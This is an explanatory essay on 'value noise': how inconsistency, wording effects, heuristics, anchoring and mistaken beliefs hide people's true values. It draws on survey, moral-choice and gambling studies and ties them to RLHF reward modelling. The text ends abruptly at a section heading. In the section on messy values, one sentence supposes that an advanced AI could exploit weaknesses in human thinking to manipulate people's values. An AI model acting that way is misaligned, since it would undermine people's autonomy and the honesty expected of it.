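# Value noise: how mistakes, heuristics, vagueness and misinformation hide what people value

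## What true values are and how answers can miss them

Value noise is everything that makes a person's choices or answers differ from what that person values. It is not a standard term. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have mostly studied its parts, under names such as random error, bias and mistaken preference. Value noise is a problem for anyone who has to infer what people want from their behaviour alone, such as a council running a consultation or a doctor asking a patient to choose a treatment. AI developers also face it when they train models on people's ratings of the models' outputs, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

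Suppose a city surveys its residents on whether to fund longer prison sentences or rehabilitation programmes, and one resident ticks "longer sentences". The city does not know why she chose that, so it can infer little about her values.

### Values, preferences, choices and opinions

Her tick is a stated opinion, while a vote in a referendum on the same question would be a choice, which is an action. Either may reflect a preference. *Preferences* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to a person or group and ranks one thing against another. People can prefer one outcome to another without being able to choose between them, as with the prizes in a lottery.

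The resident probably wants longer sentences for the sake of something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* describes a way to find out what that is: ask why a thing is good, ask the same about the answer, and continue until the only reply left is that it just is good. The resident might say that longer sentences keep offenders off the streets, which means fewer robberies and so fewer people hurt. If she has nothing further to add, then sparing people harm is a final value for her, something she cares about for its own sake. Everything earlier in the chain has only instrumental value, because she wants it for what she thinks it leads to. (Many philosophers call final value "intrinsic", but Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, keep that word for value that depends on a thing's internal properties.) The chain could also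 have stopped sooner. Some people believe the guilty deserve to suffer whatever the consequences, and for them punishment itself is a final value.

Two residents can tick the same box even though their final values differ. They can also share a final value but choose differently, because one believes that prison cuts crime and the other believes that rehabilitation does. What people pick depends on their beliefs as well as their values, and the more complicated the choice, the more it depends on their beliefs.

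A bare ranking of A above B does not record any of this. AI researchers have recently made this criticism of their own field. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not basic. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that preferences mix values indiscriminately with other signals, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises developers for using preferences in place of values when they train models with RLHF.

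### Four ways the resident's answer can mislead

Her answer may depend on the day. She fills in the form the morning after a burglary on her street, and might have ticked the other box a month later. People are less consistent than they think, even on questions of fact. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein mention software developers who estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take. Their two estimates differed by 71% on average.

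A person's answer may depend on how the question is worded. Hansen and Navarro (2026), in *Youth on trial*, asked 1,193 American adults how courts should sentence juveniles who commit murder, and varied how the question described the offender. Calling him a "child" instead of an "individual under the age of 18" lowered support for harsh sentences. The form of the question also matters. In YouGov's *The public give tougher sentences than the justice system*, people in England and Wales set sentences crime by crime, and 67% gave burglars more than the 17 months that courts handed down on average in 2024. In YouGov's *Most people see prison as appropriate for violent crimes*, Britons chose between pairs of reforms. Prevention and rehabilitation were among the most popular, and lenient sentencing was the least popular. The two results are compatible, since a person can want both longer sentences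 and more rehabilitation, but a newspaper with only one of them would describe the public differently depending on which one it had.

A question that makes people choose between punishment and rehabilitation can also miss what they value. The Alliance for Safety and Justice, an American advocacy group, asked crime victims to choose between sentences that keep people in prison "for as long as possible" and shorter sentences with more spending on prevention and rehabilitation. Victims preferred the second option by 61% to 27%, but neither option suited a victim who wanted somewhat longer sentences and better programmes. Asking about punishment and rehabilitation separately has a different problem, because some people agree with whatever a survey puts to them. *The Pragmatic American* suggests that this tendency may explain part of the apparent public support for both.

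The resident may also have no view. She has never thought about sentencing, but the form has two boxes, so she ticks one. Or her view may rest on a mistake. She wrongly believes that rehabilitation programmes never stop anyone from reoffending, and she would have ticked the other box had she known the truth. The city receives the same tick in all these cases.

### Bias and random error

Statistics offers a way to divide up the damage. Let V be the resident's true position on a scale from 0 (all the money to longer sentences) to 100 (all of it to rehabilitation), and let X be the number she gives when someone asks her. Write X = V + b + e, where b is a constant push in one direction, the bias, and e is a random error that averages out to zero. Squaring the miss, X − V, gives b² + 2be + e². Over many askings the middle term averages zero, because e does, which leaves:

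mean squared error = bias² + variance of the random error

In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist tells Nesterak that the equation is "completely trivial" but extremely important, because it treats scatter and bias equally as sources of error.

Suppose V is 60 and the resident answers 40, 50, 50 and 60 on four occasions. Her average is 50, so the bias is −10 and its square is 100. Her answers differ from that average by −10, 0, 0 and 10, and the mean of the squared differences is 50. Adding the two gives a mean squared error of 150. Calculating it directly gives the same result, since she misses 60 by 20, 10, 10 and 0, and the squares 400, 100, 100 and 0 average 150. If her random errors are independent, a pollster who averages four answers can expect to cut the random part from 50 to 12.5, but the squared bias stays at 100 however many answers are averaged.

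An observer can measure the variance without knowing the true value, but not the bias. Kahneman and colleagues compare this to looking at a shooting target from behind, where the bullet holes are visible but the bull's-eye is not. The viewer can see how widely the shots scatter, but not whether they centre on the right spot. In the resident's case, the variance of 50 comes from her four answers alone, while the bias depends on the assumption that V is 60. There would be no bias if V were 50, and if it were 30, the bias would be 20 in the other direction and the total error would be 450.

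Even scatter in people's answers may not be error when the subject is values. Kahneman defines noise as unwanted variability, which is narrower than "value noise" because it excludes bias. His main cases are professionals in one organisation who ought to agree, such as underwriters pricing the same risk, and he accepts that nobody should want all film reviewers to be identical. Two residents who give different numbers may value different things. If one resident gives different numbers in March and June, the difference is error only if her values did not change in between.

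The formula assumes that V exists. That assumption is harmless for a doctor's diagnosis, because the patient has some disease whether or not anybody finds out which. The dispute is over whether there is likewise a fact about what the resident truly values, and what kind of fact it would be.

### Three meanings of "true values"

One answer is that true values are stable dispositions, meaning lasting tendencies that explain a person's behaviour. This is close to the mentalism that Dietrich and List (2012) defend in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, the view that preferences are real in the same way as electrons, which nobody observes directly but the best science needs. Guala, a philosopher of economics, avoids the commitment to mental states and describes preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and may have many different underlying causes. In the prison question, if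 the resident corrects her belief about reoffending, her disposition to favour longer sentences may vanish while her deeper disposition to care about victims remains.

Another view is that a person's true values are what she would endorse under better conditions. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi separates a person's actual preferences from her informed ones, the preferences she would have if she had all the relevant information and made full use of it. His example is a man with pneumonia who asks for medicine B because he wrongly thinks it is the best, when A would cure him and B would do almost nothing. Harsanyi says the man's informed preference is for A and calls his request for B a mistaken preference. But nobody can observe an informed preference, which Harsanyi grants is a theoretical construct.

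The remaining answer is that people have no true values beyond their choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not gone that far, but the habit of reading preferences straight off choices remains strong. An economist named Nielsen, quoted by Caltech, explains the attraction with the example of a shopper who picks apples over oranges. We naturally infer that she prefers apples, and telling her that she made a mistake and really likes oranges more "sounds crazy".

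This last position is meant to need no access to anyone's mind, but it has trouble doing without it. The encyclopedia describes a dinner guest, Erna, who politely declines the last apple in the bowl but would take it if there were also an orange. If an observer records only the fruit, her choices break the consistency rules that economists use to build a preference ranking from choices. Her choices make sense once the observer distinguishes "an apple" from "the last apple", but the observer has to guess what she was thinking to know that this distinction matters to her. *Principle of Revealed Preference* (2008) points to preferences that involve no choice, such as liking one season better than another. Schipper argues that economics founded on choice alone has content that no general choice procedure could reveal.

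What counts as an error depends on which meaning one adopts. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, imagine a person who watches a coin land the same way several times and then accepts a lower payoff to bet on a change. She may like betting on changes, but it is far more likely that she likes money and commits the gambler's fallacy, the belief that the other side of the coin is now "due". Her bet is a mistake on two of the views, but on the choice-only view it just reflects an unusual taste. The bets alone are consistent with both explanations, which is a simple case of a general impossibility result about inferring values from behaviour.

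The resident's four possible slips sort themselves in the same way:

| Her answer... | True values as dispositions | True values as what she would endorse | True values as choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| varies by day | error around a steady tendency | error, unless she learned something in between | several choices, none more correct than the others |
| follows the wording | error, if she has a tendency that the wording does not affect | error, if she would see that the versions ask the same thing | choices in two different situations |
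| comes from no view | no value to miss | possibly misses a view she would form on reflection | a preference like any other |
| rests on a false belief | a real preference that misserves her final values | error | no error |

The disagreement matters most in practice in the bottom row. A city that takes the choice-only view will fund the longer sentences, while one that follows Harsanyi may feel entitled to overrule her tick based on a preference she has never expressed.

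### Contradictory, underdefined, changeable and manipulable values

The values themselves may also be messy. In *Defining the ways human values are messy* (2018), Stuart Armstrong uses four terms to classify this messiness. He writes about AI safety and is interested in what an AI system would have to cope with if it tried to work out a person's values, but the terms apply to any attempt to do so.

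Values are contradictory when a person holds firm opinions that conflict. Armstrong's examples include enjoying food while wanting to be thin, and being loyal to family while holding more universal values. The resident's values would be contradictory if she were firmly committed both to giving offenders what they deserve and to minimizing the number of victims, and these goals required different budgets.

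Values are underdefined when a person has no strong opinion and her answer can change with the phrasing. Armstrong's earlier post, *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, gives an example from around 1950. In it, 36% of Americans agreed that communist journalists could report freely from the United States when that question came first, but 73% agreed when a question about American journalists in the Soviet Union came before it. Armstrong thinks asking for the "real" values of the people who would have switched is the wrong question, since most of them held soft versions of both press freedom and nationalism, and the opening question triggered one more than the other. He sees no sharp line between underdefined and contradictory values, because underdefined values become contradictory as soft opinions harden.

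Values are changeable in that they shift, often predictably, with social pressure, new roles in life or new information. Armstrong suspects that people fail to notice most of these shifts in themselves. Values are also manipulable in that a skilled person, or potentially an advanced AI, can exploit weaknesses in human thinking to push them in a chosen direction. Armstrong counts manipulability as a subset of changeability with a different emphasis.

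Each condition makes the V in the error formula harder to define or measure. If values are contradictory, there are two candidates for V and no agreed way to weigh one against the other. If values are underdefined, V may have no exact number. If values change over time, V has to be specified for a particular date. If values can be manipulated, the person trying to measure V may change it.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, the user zulupineapple objected that much of this is not a mess. The commenter argued that wanting food and also wanting to be thin is an ordinary case of balancing two aims, and that it is reasonable to change one's values after experience. The commenter used to value food above weight, then got fat, had health problems and decided to value weight more. Zulupineapple called this "what a perfect Bayesian would do", meaning someone who revises beliefs in proportion to the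 evidence.

The objection is a good one, although the example may not show a change of values in the strict sense. Someone who cared about feeling well all along, and then learned what overeating does, has revised an instrumental value and kept the final one. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, by Armstrong, makes a similar point: people seldom want to be slim for its own sake and mostly want the health, happiness or status they expect to follow. A person who gets slim and gains none of these has discovered an error. So a shift in someone's answers is not in itself a sign that anything went wrong. Armstrong also lists social pressure beside experience as a cause of change, but giving a new answer under social pressure is not the same as learning. If the resident comes to favour rehabilitation after watching a nephew go through a programme and stay out of trouble, she has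 probably learned something, though from a single case. The city could not distinguish this from a change caused by an advertising campaign with invented figures if its survey recorded only her old and new answers.

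## Answers that change when the question is repeated

The city could send the resident the same form again a month later. If she ticks "longer sentences" in March and "rehabilitation" in April, at least one answer does not match what she thinks now. Psychologists call this a test-retest study. They ask the same people the same question at different times, keep everything else as constant as they can, and count how often the answers differ.

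Some of the difference between her answers will be random error, because she may be tired on one of the days or happen to be thinking of a cousin in prison. Averaging several answers reduces this error only if she has a settled view for them to scatter around, and it doesn't reduce any bias.

### Retesting moral choices

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in years of life gained, number of elderly dependants, time spent waiting, hours they could work after the transplant and level of obesity. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came back twice in every session. The researchers randomly swapped the patients' sides and reordered the features in these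 pairs to make them harder to recognise. They recruited 82 people and analysed the 52 who gave at least half of the 600 answers.

Three of the repeated pairs were easy. In one, patient A would gain 20 years of life and patient B only 10, and A was equal or ahead on everything else. Nearly everyone chose A. The other three pairs were controversial. In one, A would gain 10 years, had one elderly dependant and had waited five years, while B would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three. Choices on that pair split 53% to 47%.

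The researchers measured stability as the percentage of times a participant chose the patient they picked more often in a given pair. Someone who chose A 17 times out of 20 was 85% stable on that pair. Average stability was between 99.0% and 99.6% on the easy pairs, and between 85.8% and 87.9% on the controversial ones.

The measure cannot fall below 50%, because it counts whichever option a participant chose more often. Someone who chose A only 8 times out of 20 must have chosen B 12 times, and so scores 60%. Random answers also score above 50% on average, because twenty coin flips rarely split exactly ten and ten. The more frequent side comes up 11.8 times on average, so a participant who answered by coin flip would be about 59% stable, which is the baseline for the 86% figure.

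The 86% figure means that 14% of answers depart from the participant's usual choice. Two answers picked at random from someone who is 86% stable differ 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14), so people change their answer more often than the 14% might suggest.

The pair that split 53% to 47% had a stability of 86.4%. If everyone had been guessing, the split would have looked much the same but stability would have been near 59%, so most of the split came from disagreement between people. Individual stability on the controversial pairs ranged from 50% to 100%, and only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six. Misclicks explain little of this, because after each choice a window showed which patient would get the kidney and let participants go back, which they did less than 2% of the time.

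In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to rate acts in six sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which someone can cause one person's death to save five others. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", then rated it again about a week later. On average, 14% of the ratings crossed the midpoint, ranging from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. Nearly half of the participants never crossed it. This 14% compares two occasions, so it indicates steadier people than the 14% in the kidney study. Someone who is 92% stable by the kidney measure would give different answers on two occasions about 15% of the time.

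Both studies used online volunteers with nothing at stake. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that people may not engage with an invented dilemma as they would with a real one, in which case some of the changes in their answers come from the survey and wouldn't happen in real decisions. Boerstler and colleagues say that doctors or kidney patients might change their answers more or less often than the volunteers did.

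### Close calls and the logistic choice model

Why would the same person be 99% stable on one pair and 86% on another? The usual explanation is that the controversial pair is a close call for her. Researchers express this with the logistic choice model, also known as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(uA − uB)))

Here uA and uB are how much the person values each option, and b is how closely her choices follow those values. If b is zero she chooses at random, and if b is very large she almost always takes the option she values more. How often she chooses A depends on the difference uA − uB multiplied by b. She chooses A 50% of the time when that product is 0, 73% when it is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 98% when it is 4. Choosing A 86% of the time corresponds to a product of about 1.8, and 99% to about 4.6.

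The formula follows from a simple model of error. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for many options, in which noise adds a random amount to each option's true value and the person ranks the totals. If the random amounts follow the Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell-shaped curve, choices between two options obey the logistic formula, and b is 1 divided by the spread of the noise. However, choices determine only the product of b and u. Doubling b and halving every u gives exactly the same predictions, so choices can't distinguish a careless person with strong values from a careful person with weak ones.

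In the kidney study, u is a weighted sum of a patient's features, and Boerstler and colleagues estimated each participant's weights from that participant's choices. On the controversial pairs, people were more stable when their own weights put the two patients further apart (a correlation of 0.43). The number of features to compare seemed to matter much less, since people were 99% stable on one easy pair whose patients differed on all five features. Haste was not the problem either, because people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. On the pair that split 53% to 47%, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for answers that matched the participant's usual choice.

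The correlation is partly circular, because the researchers estimated each participant's weights from all of their answers, including the repeated ones. Someone who wavers on a pair will tend to get weights that make the pair look close. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) avoided this in a larger kidney study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, by estimating the weights from the other pairs only. They too found that people's answers were less stable on pairs that were close by their own weights.

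Someone who changes their answer to a close call is not necessarily making an error. A participant who has no preference between two patients can pick different ones on different days and still have consistent views. But the outcome matters to the patients, and Boerstler and colleagues think a system that helps to allocate kidneys should detect when the people it learned from had no preference.

Unfortunately, the answers that change most often are also the ones researchers most need. To learn how a person trades years of life against years of waiting, they have to show her pairs in which each patient is ahead on one. Active learning, in which a program picks the most informative question each time, therefore tends to select close calls. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested it on simulated people. In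 one test they added noise after the simulated person had worked out the value of each option, and a Bayesian form of active learning still beat questions picked at random. In another they added noise to the weights, so that the person valued a year of life differently from one question to the next. Active learning then helped only if the noise was small. It also did badly when simulated people with many features to weigh switched to entirely new values partway through, because it kept choosing questions based on answers that no longer applied.

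### Moral change or noise

If a participant picks a different patient because she has learned something between sessions, her stability score falls even though she has made no error.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tried to find out how many of the changes they saw were made for good reasons. They brought 241 participants back for a third round, expecting that a change of mind for good reasons would usually last. Instead, the odds of a reversal in the third round were almost five times as high for judgements that had already reversed once. They also asked participants whether they had changed their minds about any dilemma after thinking it over or discussing it. Those who said yes accounted for only 19% of the earlier reversals. The researchers conclude that reasons do not explain most of the changes.

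The result from the third round is weaker evidence than it looks. If each answer varied randomly around a fixed view, two differing answers would be equally likely to come in either order, so half of all reversals would be reversed again in the next round, however stable the person is. Overall, 12% of judgements reversed in the third round, and fivefold odds on that base imply that roughly a third of the earlier reversals were reversed again. Some of the changes therefore seem to have lasted, although that doesn't show that there were good reasons for them.

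*Moral Change or Noise?* studied more people over more sessions. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of five sessions. Each session had 60 choices between patients who differed on up to eight features. Participants departed from their usual choice on repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. People who relied on many features or took longer to answer gave less stable answers.

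Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate decision model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often the models agreed about thousands of new pairs. Agreement fell as the sessions got further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Models fitted to different sets of 60 answers will disagree somewhat even if the person never changes. Boerstler and colleagues had measured this effect by simulating participants who followed one fixed rule without error. Models of the same simulated participant from different sessions agreed on 89% of pairs, compared with 80% for real people and 73% for models of two different people. So part of the apparent inconsistency comes from the fitting. But fitting problems should be no worse across two weeks than across two days, so the fall in agreement over time is better evidence of changing views than disagreement between models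 alone.

Keswani and colleagues then divided the participants at the median on both measures. The 147 people who were stable in both their answers and their fitted models tended to rely on fewer features over the sessions. The 153 who were unstable on both used many features throughout and kept changing how much weight they gave each one.

Neither pattern has an obvious interpretation. Someone who ends up looking only at years of life gained may be tired and taking the quickest way through the task, in which case her first session is the better guide to what she values. Or she may have worked out over a few hundred choices that this is what matters to her, in which case her last session is. People with shifting weights may have no settled view yet, may be treating each pair of patients as a fresh problem, or may be answering somewhat at random. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system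 should follow the earlier preference, the later one or some combination. They regard changes that come from reflection or experience as legitimate and would have the system ignore those that come from fatigue or inattention. Some existing training methods give recent answers more weight, which makes sense if people are learning. If they are not, it makes more sense to use other existing methods that treat inconsistent answers as errors and limit their influence. Researchers can't tell from the choices alone which method to use for which person, so Keswani and colleagues want them to collect people's reasons as well.

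People with unstable answers were also harder to predict. The researchers trained models on 80% of a person's answers and tested them on the rest. The error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. For a language model trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. These gaps do not prove that the models had learned the wrong values. If someone departs from her settled view 15% of the time, even a model that predicted that view perfectly would get 15% of her answers wrong. In three of four tests, however, the unstable group's errors grew with the number of questions since training, which a constant level of noise would not produce.

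### Taking the majority of repeated answers

Suppose that someone does have a settled view about two patients, and that each answer she gives matches it 85% of the time. Asked once, she will misreport her view about one time in seven. Asked five times, with the majority deciding, she will be represented correctly whenever at least three answers match:

10 × 0.85³ × 0.15² + 5 × 0.85⁴ × 0.15 + 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.97

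The 10 is the number of ways exactly three of the five answers can be right, and the 5 is the number of ways exactly four can be. Collecting only three answers instead of five would still bring the figure to 94%.

Repetition helps less with close calls. If each answer matches her view only 55% of the time, the majority of five matches it 59% of the time, and reaching 97% takes about 350 answers.

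These figures assume that the errors are independent. If she answers all five times on the same bad afternoon, whatever distorted the first answer will probably distort the others. She may also remember her last answer and repeat it. If all five answers are copies of the first half the time, the majority is right 91% of the time instead of 97%, and her answers look steadier than her judgement is. This is why the kidney researchers shuffled the patients and their features, and why Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names between their first two rounds.

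If she changes her mind between sessions, the majority of her answers can be a worse guide to her present view than her latest answer alone. For example, if she changes her mind for good after the second of the five sessions, and each answer has an 85% chance of matching her view at the time, the majority matches her present view only 71% of the time, while her latest answer matches it 85% of the time. If she changes her mind after the third session, the majority will usually match the view she has given up.

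If a respondent has no view about which of two patients to choose, five answers will still produce a majority for one of them. Someone flipping a coin would choose the same patient at least four times out of five in 37.5% of cases, and that consistency could easily be mistaken for a firm opinion.

### What response times add

The majority calculation also assumes that a person prefers the option she chooses most often. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, explain that this depends on an assumption about the noise. Economists often describe an inconsistent chooser by giving each option a fixed utility, a number for how much she values it, and adding noise that averages zero. If the noise is symmetric, so that an error of a given size is as likely to favour one option as the other, the option she picks more than half the time has the higher utility. If the noise is lopsided,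 B might come out slightly ahead of A on most days and A far ahead of B on the rest, and A could then have the higher utility on average even though she usually picks B. Nobody can observe the noise directly, and without some assumption about its shape, nobody can tell from choice frequencies which option she prefers.

In the 2018 working-paper version, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe a person choosing between 1 unit of money for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of winning 20. Her utility from a sum of money is that sum raised to a power, which varies with her appetite for risk and is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.4. She gambles when the power is above 1, which is 40% of the time. When she gambles, the gamble's utility is higher than the certain unit's by as much as 2.31, and when she declines, it is lower by at most 0.83. On average, the gamble's utility is higher by 0.05.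 An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would conclude that she prefers the certain unit, because she chooses it more often.

This example compares utilities between moods in a disputable way, by setting the utility of 1 unit at 1 in every mood. If we instead set the utility of 20 units at 1 in every mood, she makes the same choices, but the certain unit has the higher average utility, by about 0.05. We cannot tell from her choices how much a preference in one mood should count against the opposite preference in another.

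Response times could supply that information, because people tend to decide faster when the options are further apart. Psychologists have found this when people judge which of two numbers is larger, and also when they choose between colours they like. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that the time a choice takes depends on the gap in utility at that moment, with larger gaps giving faster choices. Their main result can then be put as a test. Set a time limit and count only the choices made within it. If A has at least as many as B whatever the limit, then A's utility is at least as high as B's, no matter what shape the noise has. In symbols, if p is the share of choices that go to A, and FA(t) and FB(t) are the shares of A choices and B choices made by time t, the condition is:

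p × FA(t) ≥ (1 − p) × FB(t) for every t

The test works because B can lose most of the time and still have the higher utility only if its wins are large, and large wins produce quick choices. Suppose that someone chooses patient A 12 times out of 20. If her eight choices of B were mostly slow, A leads at every time limit and we can conclude that she prefers A. If they were among her fastest, B leads at the early limits and we can't tell which she prefers. The test is also inconclusive in the gambling example, because only the gamble ever wins by more than 0.83. The quickest choices are therefore all gambles, while the certain unit leads when all the choices are counted. The test would stop the analyst from reporting the wrong preference there, though it would not identify the right one.

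The kidney results fit the assumption, since answers that departed from a participant's usual choice were slower. But response times also reflect reading speed and interruptions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that their method still works when response times contain extra noise, as long as the noise comes from an independent source and does not systematically reverse the link between large gaps and fast answers. They acknowledge that impulsive tendencies complicate matters. A person who answers immediately out of habit may appear to have a strong preference.

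Several recent papers apply the idea to reward models, which are programs that use people's choices to learn what to reward in an AI system. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) combines response times with choices so that a model needs fewer comparisons. Its method is designed to keep small mistakes about the times from biasing what the model learns about people's values. *ResponseRank* (2025) also aims to learn how strong a preference is.

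*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decisions in psychology. A person's leaning starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the gap in value, while random jolts push it back and forth. She decides when it reaches +½ for one option or −½ for the other. Her choices then follow the logistic formula with b equal to 1. Her response times add information, because the average end point divided by the average time equals the gap. For example, with a gap of 1.8, she picks the better option in 86% of choices, her average end point is 0.36 and her average time is 0.20, and 0.36 divided by 0.20 is 1.8. The paper proves that a model given only a few choices from a new person cannot always adapt to values that were absent from its training data, and that response times remove this obstacle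 if people decide as the drift-diffusion model describes.

Response times may also help when a developer has answers from many people but does not know who gave which. Suppose that 30% of raters favour A by a gap of 4 and 70% favour B by a gap of 1. The average gap favours A by 0.5, but by the logistic formula with b equal to 1, A gets only 48% of the choices. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) offers a way to recover the group's average preference from choices and response times. The standard datasets for training language models on human preferences do not yet include response times, although according to the paper, recording them would take little extra equipment. Raters who compare two long chatbot answers probably spend most of their time reading, so developers would need to separate reading time from deciding time before using it to estimate how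 strong a preference was.

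## Heuristics, anchors and framing

Repeating a question and timing the answers can help with random error, but neither reduces bias much. Suppose the true positions of the city's residents average 60 on the 0-to-100 sentencing scale, but the survey's wording pulls the average answer down to 50. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20, a survey of 100 residents gives a 95% confidence interval of about 46 to 54. A survey of 10,000 narrows the interval to about 49.6 to 50.4, which makes the city far more confident in an average that is still about 10 points too low.

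Errors like this often come from heuristics, which are shortcuts for making a judgement using only part of the relevant information. When most people take the same shortcut, their mistakes no longer cancel out. Some of the clearest evidence comes from gambling, because researchers can calculate what each bet pays on average.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. One pair was:

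- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a big-prize bet, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

On average the two bets pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. The students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they imagined owning a ticket for each bet, one at a time, and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

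The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but they put the higher price on the big-prize bet 88% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the big-prize bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, a pattern psychologists call preference reversal. The opposite pattern, choosing the big-prize bet and then pricing the safe bet higher, was rare, and 83% of the students never showed it. So someone who saw only the choices and someone who saw only the prices would often disagree about which bet a student valued more.

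Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether random slips could explain this. If so, each student would have one true favourite in each pair and sometimes report the wrong one, with one error rate for choices and another for prices. Such slips would pull the big-prize bet's share of both the choices and the price comparisons towards 50%. It won 49% of the choices and 88% of the price comparisons, so the same true favourites could produce both figures only if the choices were nearly random. But the choices were related to the prices. Students had chosen the safe bet 73% of the time when they priced it higher, and 48% of the time when they priced the big-prize bet higher. They also weren't indifferent between the bets, as they rated the strength of their preferences at about 3 on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), whether or not they went on to reverse them.

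The proposed explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win, which is already in dollars, and adjust it down too little for everything else. Some students multiplied the prize by the chance of winning it and ignored the possible loss, which gives $5.28 for the big-prize bet and $3.96 for the safe one. Others subtracted a fixed sum from the prize. Subtracting $3, for example, gives $13 and $1. Both shortcuts give the big-prize bet the higher price. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, because they can compare the chances and the losses directly.

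A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this account. The size of the losses affected only choices, and the size of the prizes affected only prices. Participants chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the other bet had the larger loss, and 34% of the time when the safe bet did. Reversals were less common in this experiment, which asked for buying prices instead of selling prices, because people no longer priced the big-prize bets far above their average payoff. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) also concluded that reversals happen mainly because people overprice bets with a low chance of a large payoff. They attribute the overpricing to scale compatibility, meaning that people give more weight to a payoff in dollars when their answer is also in dollars.

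Economists suspected that the effect would vanish with real money and careful instructions. Lichtenstein and Slovic had already tried both with 14 students, who saw every bet three times and heard their earlier answers before giving a final one. Six of them reversed at every opportunity and five did so sometimes. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also report reversals among gamblers in a casino. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, then ran experiments that they openly designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics, but the reversals still occurred. Collins and James (2015) describe the effect as robust to Grether and Plott's changes of method, although they note that Cox and Grether reduced it in 1996.

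### Prices that follow a social security number

Anchoring occurs when a number that people have just seen pulls the next number they give towards it. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports the best-known experiment on anchoring and prices, in which 55 business students saw six products with an average retail price of about $70. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. A random draw could lead to a real sale. Students would buy only if a randomly drawn price fell below their stated maximum, and would then pay the drawn price, so it was in their interest to state their true maximum.

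Here is what students in the lowest and highest fifths of social security endings said they would pay on average:

| Product | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness, meaning that the overall level of the prices is largely arbitrary but prices for related things are sensible relative to each other.

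They explain this with a student whose number ends in 25. Before the experiment she has no exact price in mind for either wine, only a range of acceptable ones, say $5 to $30 for the average bottle and $10 to $50 for the rare one. Because $25 falls inside both ranges, her values don't determine whether she should pay it, but she has to answer and agrees to buy the average bottle. That answer constrains her later ones. If the average wine is worth at least $25, the rare wine must be worth more, so her maximum prices for both will be above $25, with the rare wine's higher. Had her number ended in 08, she might have given much lower prices in the same order.

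A person who remembers her first answer and stays consistent with it will pass the usual tests of consistency, however she arrived at that answer. This matters because economists often treat orderly choices as a sign of real preferences. Ariely and colleagues cite a related point from Gary Becker, who pointed out in 1962 that even shoppers who picked at random from what they could afford would buy less of a product when its price rose.

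To rule out the possibility that the students knew too little about the products, Ariely and colleagues used an experience that people could sample in full. Before playing 132 people an unpleasant 30-second tone over headphones, the researchers told some that they would be asked whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and told others 50 cents. Everyone then named the payment they would need to listen to further tones of different lengths. The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for 40.

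### How solid anchoring is

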